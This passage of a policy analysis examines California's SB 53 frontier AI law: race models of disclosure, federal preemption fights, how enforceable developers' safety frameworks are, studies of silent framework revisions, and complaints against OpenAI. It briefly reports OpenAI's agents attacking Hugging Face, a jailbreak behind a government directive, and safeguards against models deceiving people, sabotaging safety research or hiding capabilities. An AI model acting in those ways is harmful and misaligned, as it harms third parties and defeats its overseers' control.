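| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 15% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 30% |

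A higher μ means skill matters more to winning, relative to cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger, and teams that know everything are worse off here than teams that know nothing. They also found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger.

But with or without a disclosure law, developers are not as ignorant as the first row assumes, because each knows roughly how capable its own models are. Disclosure would tell a developer its rival's capability as well. In this example, that added knowledge does not change the average risk when μ is 1 and doubles it when μ is 3.

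The model also assumes that teams guess sensibly about what they don't know, but real developers may overestimate their rivals. A leader who is 0.6 ahead but thinks it is only 0.2 ahead will choose a safety level of 0.2. If it learned the truth, it could triple that to 0.6. A leader who learns that the race is closer than it thought would cut its precautions. Whether disclosure helps therefore depends partly on whether developers overestimate the competition, which can't be determined from the model.

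Disclosing a frightening risk assessment might not make developers more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who choose between waiting and deploying, and finds that the size of the potential catastrophe doesn't affect their choice. Everyone shares the catastrophe, so it appears identically in every player's payoff and cancels out.

Suppose a developer would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% whether the developer deploys or lets a rival deploy instead. The expected loss is 100 units either way. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 10,000 units, the expected loss is 1,000 either way, and the developer still has no reason to wait.

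The argument fails if waiting makes a catastrophe less likely. If waiting lowers the chance from 10% to 8%, it reduces the expected loss by 20 units in the first case and 200 in the second, so learning that a catastrophe would be worse does strengthen the case for waiting. A developer would expect waiting to lower the risk if it trusted its rivals to wait too. The model is therefore a reason to doubt that risk assessments alone slow a race, but disclosure could still help by giving rivals reason to trust each other.

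### Capabilities and safety practices

In the race models, a developer's capabilities and its caution are separate, and SB 53 requires some disclosure of both. The law reveals less about capabilities than one might fear, because by the time a large developer has to publish its risk assessments, rivals can test the released model themselves. Information about unreleased models would be more useful to a competitor, but the September 2025 amendments made the summaries containing it confidential. That change weakened public scrutiny, but it also removed most of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

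Disclosing safety practices could help limit the race. In a model of a race between two teams, if both could bind themselves to complete safety, the stronger team would still win and nobody would risk a disaster. But the weaker team gains by cheating, so each team needs to know that the other is keeping its promise. SB 53 provides part of this assurance, because a large developer must follow its published framework until it changes the document. However, developers' frameworks don't have to match, nobody has to check them, and they may include little about the speed of development.

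Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, makes a stronger claim for laws of this type in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He compares the act to New York's cybersecurity rules, which formalized what responsible companies already did without driving Wall Street out of the state. Those rules are decent evidence that a state can turn good practice into law without losing an industry, but they don't show whether companies compete less recklessly afterwards. AI companies could keep to their existing precautions while building more dangerous models every few months.

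### Legitimacy and political will

Some of SB 53's supporters presented it as an aid to the race. In a California Senate press release, Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media said that "for America to win the AI race", Americans needed to know and trust that AI is safe. Pessimists object to this use of trust. A developer could appeal to trust in the same way by telling a legislative hearing that it complies with SB 53. A true claim would be legal even if the audience took it to mean that the company's models are safe. Hearing transcripts and lobbying letters are mostly public, so a researcher could count how often developers make this claim.

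On the other hand, the race's strongest supporters don't act as though disclosure laws protect them from criticism. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026) reports that when the White House proposed overriding state AI laws in March 2026, its AI advisor David Sacks complained that a patchwork of state rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". Those rules include transparency requirements.

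It is unclear whether passing a weak law would reduce support for a strong one. Psychologists have studied whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* cites a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, which found mixed results, sometimes showing the opposite effect. That research is about individuals, and a legislature may work differently.

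Events since SB 53 don't fit the objection well. Examples include California's audit framework and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). On the day Newsom signed SB 53, RAISE's sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) that California had shown such safeguards to be "both necessary and possible". New York's legislature had already passed RAISE that June, so SB 53 could only have helped get the governor's signature. State AI legislation kept rising nationwide in 2026 despite federal opposition, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

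Colorado went the other way in May 2026, when it replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". So a weaker law can displace a stronger one. But the AI company xAI and the Justice Department were challenging Colorado's act in court, and their lawsuits probably explain the retreat better than California's example does.

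Interest in real limits grew in Washington. After previews of Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026 raised fears about cyberattacks, the Trump administration considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In June a government directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that the government cited a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

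In July, members of both chambers of Congress introduced bills that would require testing before deployment and the ability to shut down the most powerful systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

These events are evidence against the idea that a disclosure law exhausts political will, but they don't show that SB 53 created any. Judging by the reports, a preview and a jailbreak alarmed officials, and the documents SB 53 requires played no visible part.

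The pauses of 2026 support the same conclusion, because the companies chose them and SB 53 did not require them. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for October. Anthropic said the government directive it received was compulsory, but that directive did not come from SB 53 either.

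Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to the news agency ANI, while ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The race model would predict the call for coordination, because a developer that slows down alone may lose.

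Amodei's essay appeared about two weeks after OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the Hugging Face attack. Those disclosures may well have strengthened his case, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they did. SB 53 deserves little credit for the disclosures, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's incident report.

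The best argument that disclosure laws lead to limits is that they help governments build the competence to enforce them. *Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for governments facing powerful AI, recommends reporting requirements so that officials learn to collect and analyze information about frontier systems. A state that wanted to cap training runs would need staff who could identify them. SB 53 gives California some practice, although reading company-written summaries is very different from inspecting a data center.

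### The danger of a federal ceiling

The most serious version of the objection concerns a federal disclosure law modeled on SB 53. Such a law could allow stricter state laws or forbid them. If it forbade them, it would stop states from limiting the race between developers.

Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), though he also predicted that audit requirements might return under California's next governor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had already argued against making the act a national standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls it a first step toward transparency but objects that it has no systematic way to verify compliance. It also quotes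 Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns more generally that weak federal standards would "effectively function as a moratorium" because they would block states from passing strict ones.

In its March 2026 AI framework, the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", the Los Angeles Times reported. An executive order of December 2025 had already set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. Neither document is a statute, and MultiState concludes that only Congress can fully stop the growth of state AI laws.

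In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that borrowed heavily from SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold, much the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the term "frontier AI framework". It went further than SB 53 by requiring independent audits every six months and allowing fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI systems are built.

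That exchange is close to what pessimists fear. The audits would have been a gain, but no state could have restricted training during those three years, and the draft as reported set no federal limit instead. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah with his own AI safety bill, criticized a three-year clause in a later version, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI".

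Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a narrower clause. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Under that wording, states might still be able to limit training or release, but they could not improve on SB 53's disclosures. Much would depend on how broadly courts read the three areas.

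Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only less stringent state laws and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

A floor would largely answer the ceiling argument, although somebody would still have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. For instance, it is hard to say whether a state law that requires annual audits but not incident reporting would protect people more than the federal bill.

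As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden SB 53 and seemed unlikely to do so soon. At the panel Keith covered, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of EPIC expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

SB 53 also can't fairly be blamed for the campaign to override state laws. Kleinman notes that in the summer of 2025, before Newsom signed the act, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to block state action. Without SB 53, Congress would have had one fewer model for a disclosure law, but opponents of state regulation would still have wanted a federal limit on it, possibly without any federal rules in its place.

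## Checking whether a self-written framework binds its author

Under SB 53, large developers write the safety rules that the state enforces against them. The accountability objection is about both catching and punishing breaches and what the frameworks say. A framework may promise so little, or be so easy to change, that the developer can hardly break it.

### How the act turns a policy into a duty

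Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy mostly risked embarrassment. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and each verb covers a different failure. A company fails to publish if it keeps its protocols private, to implement if it publishes them but assigns nobody to the work, and to comply if it skips a working procedure to meet a launch date. The penalty clause, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" or to follow its own framework.

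Suppose a developer writes that before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons, and then releases one without the test. In 2025 that was a broken promise, but now the Attorney General can sue without having to prove that the model hurt anyone or that the test would have found anything.

How much the duty requires depends on what the developer wrote. The enacted text requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each of the ten topics. An earlier version, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required a protocol that "describes in specific detail" matters such as the company's testing procedures. A company that wrote only "we assess biological risk using internal and external methods" would have had trouble meeting the earlier requirement, but it has arguably described an approach, as the enacted text requires.

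The act uses the word "adequacy" in only one of the ten topics. A developer must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but the act lets the developer decide what counts as adequate.

### Could a developer promise "essentially nothing"?

In a November 2025 brief, ARI, the campaign group that opposed making SB 53 a national standard, finds that the act lacks verification, standards, a way to update the law, and emergency powers.

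ARI expects that without outside verification, enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and so will reach only fairly egregious cases. Its points about updating the law and responding to emergencies are mainly advice to Congress. ARI concedes that California's active legislature can probably amend SB 53 when necessary. Congress is much slower, so ARI wants a federal agency to be able to change which developers, framework topics and incidents a national law covers. It also wants federal experts to have legal authority to act if they learn that a catastrophe is happening or imminent.

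ARI claims that SB 53 doesn't prevent a big AI company from saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. It adds that the act doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use, and that a developer can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. ARI contrasts this with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safety protocols. For a federal law, ARI suggests that agencies set minimum measures, perhaps drawn from companies' best existing commitments.

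The Attorney General would have some good arguments that the act doesn't allow the "essentially nothing" framework. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page saying that a company has no such protocols doesn't fit that definition, so the company would have failed to publish a compliant document. Several of the ten topics also presuppose that the developer acts, for example by applying mitigations in response to its assessments. And the act requires courts to read it liberally, in line with its purposes.

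The company could reply that the Assembly committee understood the bill to require only an explanation of "whether and how" developers manage catastrophic risk, and that the Legislature deliberately dropped the demand for specific detail. Those are decent arguments for a thin framework, but weaker ones for having no protocols at all, because the definition, unlike the committee's summary, is part of the statute.

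ARI's example is therefore probably wrong as stated, but a small change fixes it. A framework could have one employee run a public benchmark on each new model and, if she finds the result concerning, email the head of product, who considers whether a mitigation is appropriate. It could also say that the company uses no third parties. With a few more sentences to cover the remaining topics, this would be a documented protocol for assessing and managing risk, and nothing in the act clearly forbids it, so the legal minimum is very low.

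ARI is right that the act contains no general duty to reduce a risk that a developer has found, but a developer that promised in its framework to withdraw a dangerous model must keep the promise. This gives companies a reason not to make such promises. A cautious lawyer would cut specific commitments from a framework because they expose the company to fines, which vague ones mostly don't.

### Changing the text

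Whether a developer can escape a commitment by revising it depends partly on whether the revision comes before or after the release. Suppose a framework rules out releasing any model above a certain danger threshold, and the company wants to release one anyway. If it releases the model first and rewrites the framework the next day, it has broken the old framework, and the revision should not undo the breach. If it rewrites the framework first, it can argue that the release complies. It then has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so the public might learn that the threshold was removed only after the model is out.

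An Attorney General could answer that a developer must follow its published framework, and that an unpublished revision doesn't count yet. The act doesn't settle this. A revision would be hard to keep secret for long, though, because the transparency report that accompanies the model must summarize the risk assessments and other steps the developer took under its framework.

The act also sets no test for a good justification. A developer could meet the requirement by writing that its competitors have released similar models, as long as that was true and was the real reason. The act also does not define a "material" modification, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change needs a justification.

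### Reading a commitment as an enforceable promise

A reader can check whether a clause in a framework binds a company by asking who must act, what triggers the duty, what the company must do, by when, and what evidence would show that it had done so. If the clause doesn't specify one of these, the company can decide it later to suit itself.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, reproduces passages from two current frameworks that show the difference. If a model crosses the high-risk threshold in testing before mitigations, Meta promises in its April 2026 framework not to deploy it externally without "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. xAI states in its June 2026 framework that it applies acceptance criteria, "incorporating a margin of security", to each risk it has identified to determine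 whether the risk is acceptable.

| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Meta | xAI |
| Trigger | Tests suggest that a model has crossed the high-risk threshold | xAI has identified a systemic risk |
| Action | Withhold the model from external deployment | Determine whether the risk is acceptable |
| Deadline | Before external deployment | None given |
| Evidence | "Strong additional evidence" that mitigations work | Criteria with a margin of unstated size |

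Meta could break its promise in a way an investigator could prove. If the company's test records showed that a model had crossed the threshold, and it released the model with no further evidence about the mitigations, the Attorney General would have a case. The weak point is the word "strong", because Meta itself judges whether the evidence meets that standard. The clause also doesn't cover use of the model inside the company.

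xAI probably couldn't break its clause unless it applied no criteria at all. Its previous framework was more exact, requiring a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. An outsider with access to the model could have checked that, but the requirement offered little protection, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

Some frameworks allow developers to loosen their own commitments under certain conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. A company that uses such a clause is still following its framework, so it doesn't have to revise the document or justify a revision. If several developers have clauses like this, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards without violating their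 frameworks.

### What twelve frameworks promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion.

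Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion. That score was 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
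| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Several details would make these documents hard to enforce. Every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most developers left themselves discretion over major decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". They also tended to promise to develop mitigations later rather than specify them in advance. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them accountable.

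The scores are low partly because of the criteria, which come from an earlier paper that shares three authors with this one and measure a young industry against practices that other industries developed over decades. Someone who doubts that nuclear safety is the right comparison won't be shocked by 18%. The peer ceiling is more informative, because a rival has already put each of those practices in writing. But the study measures what companies wrote, and a firm with a thin document may take more care than the document shows. The scores also date from before SB 53 took effect, several of the companies have since revised their frameworks, and the act may not cover all twelve.

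In the worked example about Bayes' rule, a framework was informative only if careful developers wrote more specific frameworks than careless developers did. Stelling and colleagues show that real frameworks do differ in how specific they are. Nobody has yet shown that the more specific frameworks come from more careful companies rather than from companies with larger policy teams.

### How frameworks change

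A single score cannot show whether a company has loosened its promises over time. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the same twelve developers' frameworks that could be found, along with any explanations the companies published for their revisions. Seven developers had at least two labeled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences.

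Zhu then checks whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework. Its February 2026 version promises one at least every twelve months. The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but not that the discussions may now happen half as often. Zhu calls this a partial announcement, which counts as silent on the strict measure. On the lenient measure, a change is silent only if the account doesn't point to it at all.

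Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of some kind. For those eight, the shares of silent changes were:

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| All material changes | 64% | 30% |
| Changes that weakened or removed a commitment | 70% | 33% |
| Changes that strengthened one | 52% | 30% |

The new text was public, so anyone who had kept the old version could find a "silent" change by comparing the two. But few people will do that with a long policy document, and most reporters and legislative staff are likely to read the company's summary instead.

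Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the traced changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to about 48%. But new commitments don't necessarily make up for lost ones, and 57 of the 173 came from a single revision by Meta.

The finding that companies announce weakenings less openly than strengthenings is less certain than it first appears. On the lenient measure, the gap between the two is 3 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference therefore comes from partial announcements, where a company names the subject of a change but not its direction. The coders also disagreed most about these. When two AI models independently recoded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on how fully each change had been announced fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

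There are other reasons for caution. Zhu, the sole author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other human coded independently. Every check used versions of Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, wrote some of the documents in the sample. A late re-examination cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, although the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. Eight pairs are too few to show which kinds of explanation work best. The safest conclusion is that companies' summaries miss or blur a large part of what changes, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

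SB 53's requirement to justify revisions doesn't obviously fix this, because a company can explain why it changed its framework without listing what it changed. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the act took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. There are too few cases to show that the act made things worse, but there is no sign of improvement.

In the same data, weakenings fell slightly as a share of traced changes in 2026, from 78% to 72%. This is rough evidence against the worry that legal liability drives companies toward vaguer promises, since weakenings should have become more common if it did. Microsoft's twelve-month clause is still a small example of the feared effect. SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require a review once a year, and Microsoft reduced its more frequent discussions to that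 frequency.

The requirement does add information when a company would otherwise leave a change unexplained. In March 2025 Meta edited its framework without changing the version number, and one of the edits narrowed the range of models the framework covered. A large developer that made a material change like that to its SB 53 framework today would have to publish a reason.

Zhu found no explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision of its framework, which made 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened it. xAI had retitled the document a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" two days before SB 53 took effect, so it is probably the one the company uses to comply with the law. If it is, and if xAI published no justification anywhere, the company seems to have missed the 30-day deadline for publishing one. Zhu doesn't make this accusation, and the search may have missed a justification.

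### Anthropic's two documents

All of this assumes that readers know which of Anthropic's two documents the law enforces. The better known is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. In December 2025 Anthropic added a Frontier Compliance Framework, which made the company the first major AI developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote that the new document would serve as its compliance framework for the act, while the older one would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

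Two months later, the voluntary policy lost its best-known promise. Zhu's side-by-side texts show that the promise had been shrinking for some time:

- The 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.
- The October 2024 version allowed interim measures in some of those cases and promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention this change.
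- The May 2025 version still said that Anthropic would pause training a model if its capabilities called for a higher tier of security that the company didn't yet have.
- The February 2026 version promises delay only when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

The May 2025 clause does well on the test for enforceable promises because it specified a measurable trigger, an action and a condition for resuming. The current clause depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals, which an outsider can hardly check.

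Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up the unilateral pause. But by Zhu's strict count, Anthropic did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes in its account of the revision, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

By Anthropic's description, dropping the pause pledge changed nothing that SB 53 enforces, because the pledge was in the voluntary policy. That is probably right, since the act requires "a" framework and lets the company designate it. But the voluntary policy also consists of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so an Attorney General could argue that it meets the legal definition of a framework whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic makes the distinction slightly less clear by listing the policy and its SB 53 framework under one heading on a page about its voluntary commitments.

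Even a truly voluntary policy has some legal effect, because the act bans materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk in any document. Anthropic could be liable if it falsely claimed to have run a safety test under its voluntary policy, but probably not if it sincerely promised to run the test next year and then changed its mind.

When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The framework's later history is a fair test of that claim. On 2 March 2026, six days after the new scaling policy, Anthropic revised the compliance framework's risk tiers in all four of its main risk categories. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that the revision better aligned the tiers with "evolving threat models and capability assessments", but didn't say whether they became stricter or looser. Zhu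 reports that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document, so readers can't easily find out. The act requires developers to publish a modified framework but not to keep the old one available.

So Anthropic can't abandon a commitment in its compliance framework without leaving some public trace, but the trace may be one uninformative sentence. To its credit, Anthropic publishes a changelog, which SB 53 doesn't require. It has also issued marked-up versions showing every edit for five of the eight revisions of its scaling policy, but not for the revision that dropped the pause pledge.

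When a developer divides its promises between two documents, it may also describe some in less detail than others. An earlier scaling policy set out what Anthropic expected its security audits to include, such as a sample-based check of its controls and testing by renowned outside experts. The closest surviving text is in the compliance framework, where Anthropic states that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The law now backs this commitment, which is vaguer than the earlier policy's description of the audits.

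Keeping the documents separate makes false reassurance more likely, because anyone who reads the scaling policy and knows that California enforces safety frameworks could easily assume that it enforces that policy too. There is still a reasonable case for separating them, since companies would publish fewer ambitions if every ambition in a safety policy exposed them to fines.

### Whether weak commitments are worth publishing

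Defenders of SB 53 can accept most of this and still say that a weak public commitment is better than none, because outsiders can compare it with others and criticize it. ARI grants that the act lets the public and independent experts critique what companies do. Stelling and colleagues add that when one developer adopts a practice, its rivals find it harder to call the practice impractical. They scored Anthropic at 75% for having an executive in charge of risk and the median company at zero, so a legislator could reasonably ask the other companies why they can't do the same.

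People outside the companies can make this kind of comparison even if a promise isn't enforceable, and the two framework studies show that some are willing to. But they could do most of this work without SB 53, because all twelve developers had published frameworks voluntarily after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The act adds that a large developer can no longer take its framework down, and that a newcomer has to publish one if it grows large enough.

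Criticism may also have a limited effect on what companies write. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Yet the companies in Zhu's study loosened many of their commitments while researchers and campaigners were watching. They might have loosened more without that scrutiny, but there is no way to observe that.

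Another defense is that vagueness is sometimes sensible. Anthropic argues that rules should not lock in technical approaches that may stop making sense as AI develops. This is persuasive for test methods and capability thresholds, where the science is unsettled, but much less so for governance. A company doesn't need to know how to measure the risk of a bioweapon to name the executive who can stop a release. Governance is also where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between the median company and the best existing practice, 55 percentage points. A legislature that wanted to add a minimum standard to SB 53 could start with governance without settling any scientific dispute.

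The act could also make comparison easier without setting any standard. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would supply the list, but it would not always show whether a change strengthens or weakens the commitment. Requiring this and keeping old versions online would cost companies very little, since they already have the files.

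## Checking whether a breach would be found and punished

Even an exact promise does little if a developer can break it without anyone noticing. Before a developer pays a fine under SB 53, someone has to notice the breach, the Attorney General has to investigate and sue, and a court has to find a violation and set the amount.

| Step | Who can act | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Researchers, journalists and rivals | The published framework and transparency reports, minus redactions, and the released model |
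| Noticing | Employees | Internal tests, launch decisions and whatever else their work shows them |
| Noticing | OES | Incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Investigating | Attorney General | Public documents, tips, and records he obtains by subpoena |
| Ruling | Court | The evidence that both sides produce |
| Setting the fine | Court | How severe the violation was |

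Some breaches are much easier to notice than others. Anyone can see that a company has published no transparency report, and a careful reader can see that a report omits a test the company promised in its framework. But if the company ran the test badly and reported a pass, probably only its employees know. Under the act, no official has routine access to a developer's records, so the Attorney General generally has to suspect a breach before looking for proof.

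SB 53 gives members of the public no right to sue over its disclosure duties. Employees can sue over retaliation, but they can win only a court order and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The act also excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework might escape liability for claiming to comply but could still be fined for not complying. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports the charge that late amendments narrowed who qualifies as a whistleblower. The act's whistleblower clause protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out an engineer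 on the launch team who sees her colleagues skip a safety test. California's general whistleblower statute still gives her some protection. According to the digest printed with SB 53, it covers employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of law, and SB 53 made it a violation for a large developer to break its framework. She would have less protection if she reported a danger that broke no rule. The charge is strongest for contractors, whom the act's clause does not cover.

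### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test came within six weeks of the act taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, which means it might help people do significant damage by hacking. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework, and therefore SB 53.

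The two sides disagree about when special safeguards apply. According to Nolan, the framework requires them for models with high cyber risk, to stop those models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project takes this to mean every model with a high cyber rating, and said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI reads the framework as setting a second condition. In the safety report it released with the model, it said the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacks this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that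 the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, someone would have to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, and has said it lacks a definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Attorney General would have to prove the breach in court, so uncertainty about the measurement helps OpenAI.

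The Midas Project also argues that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The criticism is fair, because a company that interprets its promises only when it wants to launch something can pick whichever reading allows the launch. But the framework's drafters may have intended the second condition all along. Their emails and early drafts might show whether they did, but outsiders can't read them.

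Supporters of SB 53 can take some encouragement from the episode. A small nonprofit compared two public documents and made a specific charge within about a week of the release, and OpenAI had to explain its reasoning in public. But OpenAI already published both kinds of document before 2026, so the difference the act made was that the nonprofit could accuse it of breaking the law.

Critics can reply that OpenAI's defense rests on unclear wording in a document OpenAI wrote. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might do the same here, but a safety framework isn't a contract and there seems to be no precedent. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would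 neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a stronger charge in September. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet SB 53's requirements. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company promises in the framework to assess each new model in four categories of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also promises to assign the model a tier from one to three in each category, and has committed to different mitigations for each of the higher tiers.

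OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a tier in any category. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document describes how its practices align with regulatory requirements. OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI also didn't explain in its reply why the tiers are missing.

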